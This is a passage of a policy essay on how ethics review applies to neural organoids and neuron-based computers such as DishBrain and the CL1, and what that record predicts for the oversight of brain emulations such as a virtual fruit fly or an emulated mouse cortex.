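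Birch also describes an experiment that he calls a wake-up call. Researchers grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded their electrical activity every week. They trained a statistical model to estimate the age of preterm babies from recordings of their brains, then gave it the organoids' recordings. For organoids older than 25 weeks, its estimates matched their real ages better than chance. He points out that the model detected similarities and did not measure differences, so the match does not make the organoids equivalent to babies' brains. But preterm babies are well past 20 weeks of gestation, so a committee that judged development by electrical activity might place an old organoid nearer to Koplin and Savulescu's line than one that judged it by structure.

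Birch's lower category, "investigation priority", covers systems that are not yet sentience candidates but might become so after more research, and that people already treat in ways that would call for precautions if they were sentient. His examples include spiders and nematode worms, one species of which has only about 300 neurons. A DishBrain culture arguably belongs in this category, since the team gave it random pulses as a penalty and further experiments could show whether it avoids them.

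Birch proposes that companies farming investigation priorities should need a licence and, where necessary, pay for research towards a code of good practice. He proposes a similar licence for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate. He had AI in mind, and it is debatable whether living neurons on a chip count as artificial. The second licence would still suit the neuron-based computing industry better than most of the alternatives, because it depends on what a company makes, regardless of who funds the work.

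### Browning and Veit on welfare

The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit belong to the working group that Ishida and colleagues represent. The group cites two 2023 papers by Browning and Veit for the view that organoids may need protection once their organisation could plausibly support sentience, and that organoids with reward pathways are a particular concern. Anyone looking after such an organoid would then have to work out its interests.

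This may be harder than avoiding pain. Koplin and Savulescu suggest that a conscious organoid could suffer from sensory deprivation, for example. If so, disconnecting a sentient culture from its game might be worse for it than leaving it connected, and a rule that simply restricted closed loops could do harm. No one knows whether any culture has an interest in avoiding sensory deprivation, and DishBrain almost certainly did not. But a reviewer would need to consider what happens to a culture between experiments as well as during them.

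### The Asilomar triggers

In *The need for a global effort*, published in *Science* a few days before the Asilomar meeting, Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025) proposed a continuing international process instead of a threshold, because they expect new developments to challenge any conclusion in such a fast-moving field. The process would gather information, encourage discussion and offer guidance when needed. An existing organisation or a new one could run it.

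Participants in the Asilomar Conference suggested defining the combinations of "size, complexity, and/or function" that should make ethical review mandatory. They also proposed comparing organoids with simple animals that seem to be sentient, and watching for sustained rhythmic activity or signs that an organoid represents its own internal state.

The conference report leaves the threshold values to academic work done alongside the drafting of guidelines over the next two to three years. It recommends that drafting should not normally wait for this work, so the first guidelines could appear without any thresholds.

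The participants described mandatory review as a step up from "simple reporting", but most organoid work does not have to be reported. It falls into the lowest category of the stem cell society's guidelines, which does not require reporting, although the conference report says that the guidelines do. One working group complained that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is under way, because there is no central register. Regulators would need one to tell who had crossed a threshold.

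### Applying the thresholds

The table applies these proposals to five systems. The last two rows are illustrative thresholds that nobody has formally proposed as triggers for review. One is a size of a million neurons, roughly the number in a bee's brain, chosen because the Asilomar participants suggested comparisons with simple animals. The other is goal-directed activity, which Ishida and colleagues discuss as a possible but disputed basis for moral concern.

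| Threshold | DishBrain culture | CL1 | 20-unit rack | Organoid with two million neurons | Joined organoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koplin and Savulescu: equivalent of 20 weeks' brain development | No | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Koplin and Savulescu: mature and able to interact with surroundings | Interacts, but not mature | Interacts in a closed loop, but not mature | Same as one CL1 | No | No |
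| Birch: working brainstem or artificial equivalent | No | No, unless software supplies one | Same as one CL1 | No | No |
| Browning and Veit: reward pathways | No | No | No | Only if designed to have them | Only if designed to have them |
| Asilomar Conference: size, complexity and function | No values set | No values set | No values set | No values set | No values set |
| Illustration: one million neurons | Just under | Just under | Only if units add up | Yes | Yes, if the parts are large enough |
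| Illustration: goal-directed activity | Yes | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | Only if connected to a task | Only if connected to a task |

The joined organoids come closest to meeting a threshold based on a specific anatomical feature. Pașca told The Scientist that his team's four-part model of a pain pathway can detect the signal but lacks the region that registers pain as unpleasant. Most people who worry about sentience would want to know before anyone added that region.

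Which systems need review depends heavily on how a regulator reads the Asilomar phrase "and/or". Suppose the thresholds were a million neurons and goal-directed activity. If a system had to meet both, DishBrain would not need review because it has slightly too few neurons, and neither would an unconnected two-million-neuron organoid in an incubator, because it has no goal-directed activity. If meeting either were enough, DishBrain and the organoid would both need review, as would any CL1 trained on a game.

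### Do neurons in separate units add up?

The Singapore rack holds about 16 million neurons if all its units are filled to the usual level. That total is well over a million-neuron threshold, but each of the rack's 20 cultures is just under it. The total is irrelevant to whether the system could have experiences while the cultures are unconnected, because nothing that happens in one affects the others. A threshold applied to a building's total would also cover an ordinary laboratory with ten large organoids in separate dishes, which could contain as many neurons as the rack.

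The number of units affects how much suffering is possible. If one culture could suffer, a rack of 20 might contain 20 sufferers, which is why Koplin and Savulescu ask researchers to use as few organoids as they can.

Joined organoids, or assembloids, are different because nerve fibres grow from one organoid to another and carry signals between them. The Asilomar Conference's report treats an assembloid as one circuit with the combined neurons of its parts. Current assembloids typically join two to four types of organoid. Four parts with two million neurons each would make eight million, though real assembloids may be much smaller.

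Operators could also connect two CL1s through software, with a program that reads the firing in one and stimulates the other in response. Each machine has few electrodes relative to its number of neurons, so the link would carry very little information compared with the activity inside either culture, though better chips would let it carry more. None of the proposals specifies how strong a connection has to be before two cultures count as one.

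A workable rule would count the neurons in each culture and require a new review before anyone made cultures exchange signals. Most racks would need no new review. The rule would also stop a company from avoiding a size limit by dividing a large culture into several small ones and wiring them together.

Regulators would also have to decide whether to count neurons or all cells. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, describes organoids of tens of millions of cells, while the Asilomar figure is one to two million neurons. Non-neuronal cells may account for much of the difference. Birch gives the Johns Hopkins programme's target as 10 million neurons, but the programme gives the figure in cells. DishBrain's published numbers also include glia.

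Even an accurate neuron count is weak evidence of sentience. Birch notes that people born without a cerebellum, which normally contains most of the brain's neurons, can have otherwise normal cognitive development. He concludes that precautions should depend on markers of sentience and not on brain size. This is a good argument against treating a culture as sentient because it is large, but a weaker one against using size to decide which projects a committee should look at, since size is easy to check and larger cultures have more room for complex organisation.

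### How simple a system would a learning threshold cover?

A threshold based on function can be very low, even though function seems closer to what matters. Ishida and colleagues distinguish "minimal consciousness", which is basic responsiveness to stimuli, from "functional consciousness", which is goal-directed activity. They do not claim that either involves feeling. Neurons fire when stimulated, so a threshold at basic responsiveness would cover every living neural culture.

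Goal-directed activity is a slightly more selective threshold. Ishida and colleagues, who include Kagan, think cultured neurons joined to a machine already seem to show it. DishBrain would qualify despite its small gains, and so would the mouse organoids that learned to balance a pole. The threshold doesn't depend on size, so a culture a hundredth as large as DishBrain's would also need stricter review if it learned to move the paddle.

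The rule would also have to specify whether the neurons or the whole system must learn. In the Bristol experiment on Braille, the learning took place in a conventional program, and in the *Doom* project the software and the neurons may both have changed. A rule about the whole system would cover these projects even if the neurons only passed signals along. If the rule counted only learning by the neurons, someone would have to freeze the software and run proper controls to apply it, which a company might not do until a reviewer asked.

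Memory would be a more useful threshold. A reviewer could ask whether a culture's improvement lasts from one session to the next while the software stays fixed. Neither DishBrain's improvement nor the mouse organoids' seems to have lasted that long. The panellists at one Asilomar session agreed unanimously that organoids are not conscious, and The Scientist reports that they relied on definitions involving the creation and retention of memories. A culture that retained its training for months would remove one of their reasons for confidence. This would not show that the culture felt anything, but outsiders could sensibly review the work again at that point.

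Birch's book sets a much higher bar for animals, for which evidence of sophisticated learning, attention, working memory or planning can support sentience candidacy. No neural culture has shown anything like this. Birch expects sentience to be easier to assess once organoids are connected to inputs and outputs, because their behaviour can then count as evidence. However, he warns that a system might fail to behave as if sentient only because it can do so little. For example, a culture that can only move a paddle up or down has no way to show distress.

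The easiest threshold to apply might be a company's own claims. A company that advertises that its neurons have learned a task could be required to show its evidence to an independent reviewer. Cortical Labs would have met this threshold in 2022. Companies could avoid review by claiming less, but that would reduce the exaggeration that scientists and ethicists complain about.

### Fixed lines or expert judgement?

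Many people at Asilomar opposed fixed limits for now. Collins, in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, an account from the Stanford institute that sponsored the meeting, reports a broad feeling that research is moving too fast for "bright lines" and that such limits could deprive patients of new treatments. Participants preferred a system that can raise concerns as they arise and offer guidance. The conference report adds that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since nobody can be confident that troubling abilities will never emerge.

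Experts who spoke to The Transmitter after the meeting disagreed about how firm the rules should be. The sociologist John Evans wants guidelines without legal force, so that scientists who broke them would face questions from colleagues. He thinks the guidelines would need re-examining every three or more years. Guo-li Ming, a neuroscientist and co-author of the *Science* article, also wants flexibility, but she thinks it is equally important to limit research that aims to create organoids with consciousness-like states, "primitive sensory capacities" or pain.

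Thresholds stated in words, like those on Ming's list, can easily cover more than people expect. Koplin and Savulescu describe organoids with rudimentary eyes whose neurons respond to light. These organoids arguably already have a primitive sensory capacity, though hardly anyone would consider them a reason for alarm.

Much of the case against fixed thresholds applies to bans rather than to review. If crossing a threshold only means that a committee has to read the proposal, a badly placed one causes some paperwork and delay, and regulators can move it later, whereas a badly placed ban could stop useful research. The Asilomar participants seem to have accepted this distinction, because they opposed premature prohibition while suggesting triggers for mandatory review. Too much paperwork is a serious problem, and several working groups warned that an onerous system would fail. But a trigger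 that combined size with a closed loop would affect few of the hundreds of laboratories that now use these methods.

Expert judgement alone has a different weakness, because without a fixed threshold the scientist or company running the project usually decides when to ask the experts. Greely complains that research on people has review boards and research on animals has committees, but nobody reviews organoids "as organoids". A fixed threshold would tell a company when it had to ask, and the experts would still be free to judge what to do next.

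Birch would also limit the experts' role. He wants evidence to determine whether something is a sentience candidate, and an informed citizens' panel to consider which precautions are proportionate. The panel would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar cases. A panel is slower than a committee of neuroscientists, but proportionality depends on values as well as facts, and the field's few specialists have many ties to the laboratories.

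The proposed bodies would also have trouble reaching companies. Karola Kreitmair, a bioethicist, suggests a standing international body and four to six regional groups in the United States to advise institutional committees. The Asilomar participants generally favoured guidance over binding regulation, and hoped that journals would require evidence of ethical review and that funders would make compliance a condition of grants. A journal could have asked the DishBrain team for such evidence in 2022, but Cortical Labs needed neither a journal nor a public grant to sell the CL1. Even a well-chosen threshold would probably not have led to a review of the CL1 unless a law or a licence condition backed it.

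### Would limits push work back to animals?

The most common objection to proposed limits is that they would lead scientists to use animals instead, which could cause more suffering. Birch takes this seriously and warns that too much caution about organoids could undermine their promise as replacements for animals. He asks review boards to weigh the speculative harm to an organoid against the known harm to an animal, without automatically favoring either option.

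The argument that restricting organoids would push researchers toward mice is strong against a general ban, which hardly anyone proposes, but weaker against review. Animal experiments often need approval too, so a similar check on a few large or long-lived cultures would not make mice the easier choice. But in the United States, a privately funded company that uses laboratory mice can fall outside both of the main federal animal policies. If such a company had to seek approval for human neurons but not for mice, it would have a reason to use mice instead.

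Most of these proposals are about human neural organoids, but DishBrain used both mouse and human neurons. A threshold that applied only to human cells would give companies a reason to switch to rodent cells. Those cells are no more able to speak for themselves, and obtaining them requires killing animals. The threshold should depend on a culture's size, connections and behaviour, regardless of species.

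How far organoids will replace animals is also uncertain. Birch notes that scientists have endorsed replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments for more than fifty years, yet the total number of animals used in research has risen drastically. He suggests that governments should consider banning an animal experiment where a less harmful organoid experiment can replace it. Such bans would secure the reduction in animal experiments that opponents of limits on organoid research promise.

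## What does this record predict for the review of brain emulations?

The record suggests that, under present rules, a laboratory would often need approval to experiment on a mouse and scan its brain, but not to run the resulting emulation. This is fairly reliable as a description of what existing rules cover, but much less reliable as a forecast of what institutions would do if an emulation seemed likely to suffer, because they have never faced that situation with a neuron-based computer.

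### Why was the review so light?

The light review of neuron-based computers has several possible explanations, and they lead to different expectations about emulation.

The simplest reading of this record is that the rules depend on where cells come from. DishBrain comes close to a controlled test. Mouse and human neurons grew on the same kind of chip and played the same game, yet the only ethics approval on the public record concerns the mice, a difference that nothing the cultures did can explain. Regulators still think this way. The HRA (2026), the British authority that oversees the ethics of health research, said in its response to the Nuffield Council's report that organoid research "comes within our remit if it involves people or their tissue".

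Scientists more often point to the lack of an agreed marker of sentience. According to the Asilomar Conference report, it seems impossible to assess organoids for consciousness without agreement on what consciousness is. That lack of agreement explains why nobody has set numerical thresholds, but not why nobody had to review the work, since committees review experiments on mice despite similar uncertainty about them.

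Progress also came in small steps. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist at the Museum of Science in Boston, worked on the stem cell society's organoid guidelines about five years before the Asilomar meeting. In WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*, he recalls that the group took a "wait and see attitude" because nobody knew how long organoids would take to become a concern. "We've gotten to the point rather quickly," he adds. He was speaking of organoids in general and worries most immediately about the animals that receive them, so he may not have been thinking of neurons on chips.

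His account still shows the weakness of waiting while a field advances gradually. If each organoid is only a little larger or older than the last, no single experiment forces anyone to reopen the guidelines. One Asilomar participant said the society has made just three substantial revisions in 18 years, and several others thought sentience might fall outside its expertise.

Private ownership explains part of the gap in oversight, because Cortical Labs and FinalSpark could sell access to neurons without a public grant and the conditions attached to it. But most university work on organoids doesn't need specialised review under the society's guidelines either.

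The most favourable explanation of this record is that the responsible bodies judged the chance of sentience to be low. *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models* summarised the National Academies' 2021 report as suggesting that existing oversight was sufficient. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in 2026 that organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. Both judgements were reasonable. However, there is no public sign that anyone outside Cortical Labs made such a judgement about DishBrain or the CL1 before it ran, and some of the rules that don't cover them, such as Britain's Human Tissue Act, were written too early to reflect one.

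Two factors together explain the evidence best. The source of the cells explains which parts of these projects went to a committee, and the low chance of sentience explains why nobody has hurried to extend the rules to the rest. Both factors lead to light review of today's cultures, but they would lead to different reviews of an emulated mouse. Institutions that respond mainly to the risk of sentience would look closely at the software because it reproduces an animal known to suffer, while those that respond mainly to biological material would review the use of the mouse and ignore the software.

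### From living neurons to emulations

The argument from this record to emulations has four premises:

1. Where anyone had to review a neuron-based computer, the reason was the material that went into it.
2. An emulation involves living tissue only while researchers are recording from a brain and scanning it.
3. No regulator, funder or scientific society has made review compulsory because of what a neural system does, such as learning or reacting as if in pain.
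4. Institutions will apply the rules they already have until someone writes new ones.

If all four hold and no new rules are made, a committee would review the scan at most, and nobody would have to review the running emulation.

The claim about material rests on one documented ethics approval and a supply contract. The universities behind Brainoware and the Johns Hopkins organoids may have carried out fuller reviews that they haven't published. If one of their committees asked what the organoids would be trained to do, the pattern is less uniform than it looks.

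The claim about tissue follows from present methods. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. Researchers record the activity of a living brain. They then chemically preserve the dead brain, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them to trace the wiring. Finally, they build a computer model. Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to test models against new recordings and against experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off, so a project may return to live animals many times. An animal committee could ask about the software each time, though it is not obliged to.

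The claim about triggers needs two qualifications. China's guidelines call for checks for signs of consciousness, but only in organoids, so a committee considers function only after the type of tissue has made the project subject to review. The stem cell society's rules for embryo models cover structures made from ordinary skin cells because those structures resemble embryos. A rule can therefore depend on resemblance instead of origin, and a good mouse emulation would resemble a mouse brain more closely than any organoid does.

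The claim about institutions is the weakest. Officials would probably put software under inanimate research materials, one of the legal categories that Ishida and colleagues list. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, sees a pattern of governance gaps across new biotechnologies, which is a reason to expect one for brain emulations too. But officials sometimes stretch old categories, and legislatures can move faster when the public is alarmed.

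### An emulated mouse cortex

Suppose a company wants to sell drug developers an emulation of one mouse's cortex. Nobody can build this yet. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped, down to the individual synapses where neurons connect, is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, roughly 0.2 per cent of the brain. If the company succeeded, today's reviewers would handle the project as follows.

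| Stage | Who would have to approve it | What they would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Recording from the living mouse | An animal research committee, or the licensing system in Britain; possibly nobody, if a private American company used laboratory-bred mice | The animal's pain and distress, and the reason for using it |
| Killing the mouse and imaging its brain | The same bodies, as part of the same project | How the animal dies |
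| Tracing the wiring and building the model | Nobody | Nothing |
| Running the model, perhaps with a virtual body | Nobody | Nothing |
| Giving the file to customers | Nobody, unless the company sets its own terms | Nothing |

This is almost the route that DishBrain's mouse neurons took, with a documented review that ended at the animals.

The other bodies that deal with neural cultures would have even less reason to act. The project has no human participants for a research ethics board to protect and no stem cells for an oversight committee to track. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposes a log of projects that use neural organoids "and similar models". This would include organoids linked to computers but not software on its own, so the company would have nothing to log. A journal would probably ask for an ethics statement, but one about the mice would be enough.

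Some proposals that no government has adopted would do better. Birch's licence for companies that risk creating an artificial sentience candidate could apply to the emulated cortex. His brainstem rule would not, because a cortex alone has no brainstem, but it might apply if the company later added software that regulated arousal and produced a sleep-wake cycle. The company might well want to do this, since a cortex without the rest of the brain would be a poor guide to how a drug affects an animal.

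The gap would be wider if the brain came from a person who had died. The American Common Rule does not protect the dead. British tissue law would cover the sections of the brain and probably the consent for taking them, but it is less clear whether the law would cover a digital map made from those sections.

### Does it matter that emulations are different?

A neuron-based computer only has to perform a task, whereas an emulation has to work the way a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A faithful emulation of a whole mouse brain would therefore include a thalamus, reward pathways and the circuits that make pain unpleasant, or working equivalents of them.

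The main reason for thinking that DishBrain did not suffer is that it lacked these structures. If an emulation had them, the remaining reason for thinking that it did not suffer would be the belief that software cannot feel anything, however closely it copies a brain. Scientists and philosophers disagree about that, so a committee could not simply apply its judgement about cultures to emulations.

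Commercial demand would make the problem worse, because customers would want the same features that worry ethicists. Some clinicians see emulation as a quick way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. An emulation that correctly predicted a painkiller's effects would have to reproduce much of what the painkiller acts on.

But fidelity would also help reviewers. Unlike a culture on a chip, an emulated mouse can be compared with a real animal, so a reviewer could ask how a real mouse would respond to the same treatment. This weakens the excuse that review must wait for an agreed marker of sentience.

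Because an emulation can be copied, one approved experiment on a mouse could lead to any number of runs. An animal committee weighs harm to a stated number of animals against the expected benefit, and that calculation would leave out any harm to the copies. Animal committees also have not had to decide whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies survive, or whether a laboratory respects the animal if it repeatedly deletes copies. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, raises both questions.

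A laboratory could stop an emulation instantly or restore it to an earlier state, which might make humane treatment easier than it is with mice. But whether the emulation was treated humanely would depend entirely on whoever held the file. It could not hide, resist or leave, and Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that conscious emulations would probably be vulnerable.

**Equipment.** A CL1 owner needs a laboratory and a supply of cells, but running an emulation would need only computers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 100 trillion calculations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single leading chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Four to seven chips would have enough, although the estimate does not include the time they would spend exchanging data.

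Making the emulation would be far harder. Images of a mouse brain at the necessary resolution would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes). *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses $1 billion as the budget threshold for mapping all the connections in a mouse brain. That is about $14 for each of its 70 million neurons, compared with roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

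This difference in cost suggests that review could work through conditions on funding the scan or publishing the map. Few organisations could pay for the scan, and the conditions could take effect before copies spread. Many people could run the result, so regulators would have to find them before enforcing a rule aimed at users.

An emulated mouse in a virtual body might squeak and flinch, which a sheet of neurons cannot do. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, told WBHM that a pain pathway made from organoids could create a public perception problem even though it lacked the circuitry for suffering. A flinching mouse would create a bigger problem, and public anxiety has led to rules before, including the 14-day limit on embryo research.

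This is a good reason to doubt that institutions would keep applying old rules. But concern might depend more on the animation than on the brain, so a crude model with a convincing body could cause an outcry while a faithful emulation that produced only numbers attracted no attention.

### Can a low-risk case predict a high-risk one?

A critic could accept all of this and still reject the forecast. Existing neuron-based computers almost certainly do not suffer, so institutions may have been right to leave them alone. But being right about this easy case reveals little about how they would handle a hard one like brain emulations.

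The history of embryo models supports the critic. The stem cell society tightened its rules in 2021 and again in 2025 as the models became more lifelike, and the Nuffield Council plans to keep the case for a law under review. On the critic's view, light review of organoids and heavy review of emulated mice would both be proportionate.

The objection is right about decisions that institutions made after looking at the evidence. The Nuffield Council's advice against a new law, for example, doesn't show how it would advise on an emulated mouse. But the record also shows how little anyone could see, because there was no central register of research and there were no reports from Cortical Labs' customers. These gaps would matter just as much if the risk were high, because even an institution that would handle a serious case well can't review one it never hears about.

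The embryo comparison is also limited because the society had already issued guidelines to the laboratories that made embryo models, and many of those laboratories had committees that were used to applying them. A company that builds emulations from published data may have no such committee and no reason to read guidelines about stem cells.

The record also shows delay. Four years after the DishBrain paper, and a year and a half after the CL1 went on sale, the British response to neural organoids so far consists of an agreement to write guidance. A similar delay would matter more for emulations, because an emulation file that had circulated for four years would be impossible to recall.

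The forecast should therefore cover only the period before a credible scientist reports that an emulation shows signs of distress, because the record gives little idea of what institutions would do after that.

### Emulation work so far

Ethical proposals for brain emulation came well before the technology. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, considered the treatment of emulated animals in *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014). He accepts that their moral status is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by a principle of analogy. Under this principle, which BioEdge quotes, researchers should handle an emulated mouse on the assumption that it may be able to feel whatever a real mouse can feel.

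Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports that Sandberg suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, and that future scientists should try to give their subjects a good quality of life. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes the argument that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, pinching a simulated one shows the same cruel impulse. This argument does not require the emulation to feel anything. It resembles Kant's view, which Ishida and colleagues discuss in connection with organoids, that cruelty to animals is wrong because it corrupts the cruel person.

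Sandberg's principle does not depend on an agreed marker of sentience, which makes it more usable than most proposals for organoids. Its weak point is the word "emulated", because developers could avoid the principle by calling their model a simulation, and the field has not agreed on what separates the two. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a whole brain if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. *Research Report* (2025), on the project's website, State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, sets the threshold at 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. No laboratory, funder or committee is known to have adopted the principle.

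In the preface to the field's main technical survey, Zanichelli and colleagues state that they do not examine ethical and social considerations or questions about consciousness. That is a reasonable limit for a technical document. But *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing the survey, suggests that accurate emulations could help scientists study "perhaps consciousness", so the subject is relevant to the project's aims. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo that relies mainly on the survey, also sets moral status aside.

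In a discussion at Asimov Press, one commenter agreed that emulation research must deal with such questions "at a certain degree of sophistication". Hyun described a similar attitude among the people who wrote the organoid guidelines.

Official bodies that have considered computer models of brains have concentrated on data. The neuroethics group of the NIH's brain research programme held two workshops on AI and neuroscience (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) and Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting*, 2025). The workshops dealt with the ethics of sharing data through large AI models of brain activity and "digital twins", which are computer models of particular people or organs. Those questions are important, but they concern protecting the people who supply the data, much as the rules for neural cultures protect the people who supply the cells.

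Emulation work has gone furthest with insects. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of the fruit fly brain in *Nature*. The model, built from a wiring map, predicted which neurons respond to tastes and trigger feeding. In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had connected this kind of model to a simulated fly body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the animated fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl.

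Eon called the result a whole-brain emulation. The model has about 125,000 of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain, or about 89 per cent. The model falls just short of one definition of a whole brain and well short of the other. The company published the code for the brain model, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that it had not released the new part, the connection to the body. Outsiders therefore could not check how much of the behaviour came from the emulated neurons.

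A wider test came in September 2026, after researchers at the Janelia research campus, with help from Google, released a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Hundreds of demonstrations followed within weeks. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes virtual flies that played a rhythm game, ran *Doom* and traded cryptocurrency, and reports that one online commenter feared people were torturing the fly. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the models are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly in the rhythm game had been overtrained on a single track.

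Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks the virtual fly is unlikely to be sentient and would not want the experiments to stop, but they still gave him "a nagging feeling of wrongness". One demonstration connects a fly model to *Super Mario 64* and, as he points out, requires users to supply their own copy of the game, so Nintendo has more control over Mario than anyone has over what happens to the fly.

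No ethics review of Eon's fly or the September demonstrations turned up in public sources. That fits the forecast but hardly supports it. The main American and British rules on animal research do not cover insects, so even the scan needed no approval under them. The models also omit most neuromodulation, the chemical signalling through substances such as dopamine that affects mood and motivation in animals. An institution would have left the models alone whether it cared only about risk or only about tissue.

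The events of September showed how quickly people can use a brain map once it is public. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a professional norm could reach nearly all of them through a few conferences, but it would not reach everyone who downloads their results.

Emulating a mouse brain would be a real test of oversight. Eon plans to emulate one, with 70 million neurons, within two years. That is about 500 times as many neurons as a fly has. The plan looks very ambitious, because current mapping projects aim to cover only 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain, and the company would probably have to infer most of the wiring. *The Mousing Problem (2026)*, a preprint that appeared days after Eon's announcement, argues that mouse emulation will turn digital suffering from a philosophical question into one scientists can measure, with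 help from existing experiments on genetically altered mice. Such measurements could show that an emulation responds to harm as a mouse does, but could not settle whether it feels the harm. A committee could ask researchers to justify the work without an answer to that question.

### What would count against the forecast?

Several developments would show that the forecast is wrong, or at least too simple:

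- **An animal committee sets conditions on the software.** It might approve a scan only if the laboratory limits what people do with the resulting emulation. This would show that existing bodies can extend their reach without a new law.
- **The publisher of a mouse connectome attaches welfare terms to the download.** Private terms would be hard to enforce, but they would amount to oversight at the point where it is most likely to work.
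- **British guidance applies whatever the material.** The BNA (2026), the British Neuroscience Association, reports that a meeting agreed to form an alliance to write guidance on neural organoids, with the Nuffield Council as coordinator. The guidance should cover sentience and ways to monitor research. The Council also wants it to name features that may indicate developing sentience. If reviewers had to act on those features in software as well as tissue, the claim that nobody uses a trigger based on function would no longer hold.
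- **A committee reviews a living culture again because of what it has learned.** This would be the most direct evidence against the claim that review follows material, and it could happen before anyone emulates a mouse.
- **An emulation company gives outsiders the power to stop a run.** It would have to do so before the run began and publish what the outsiders decided.

Other developments could be mistaken for evidence against the forecast. The forecast already predicts ethics statements about the mice killed for a scan. Privacy rules for human brain data protect donors and software safety rules protect users, so neither covers the emulation itself. Appointing an embedded ethicist would not amount to review either.

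If Eon keeps to its timetable, the first serious test of this forecast could come in early 2028. If nobody has emulated a mouse by then, a continued lack of review should not be taken as support for the forecast, because there will have been nothing to review.
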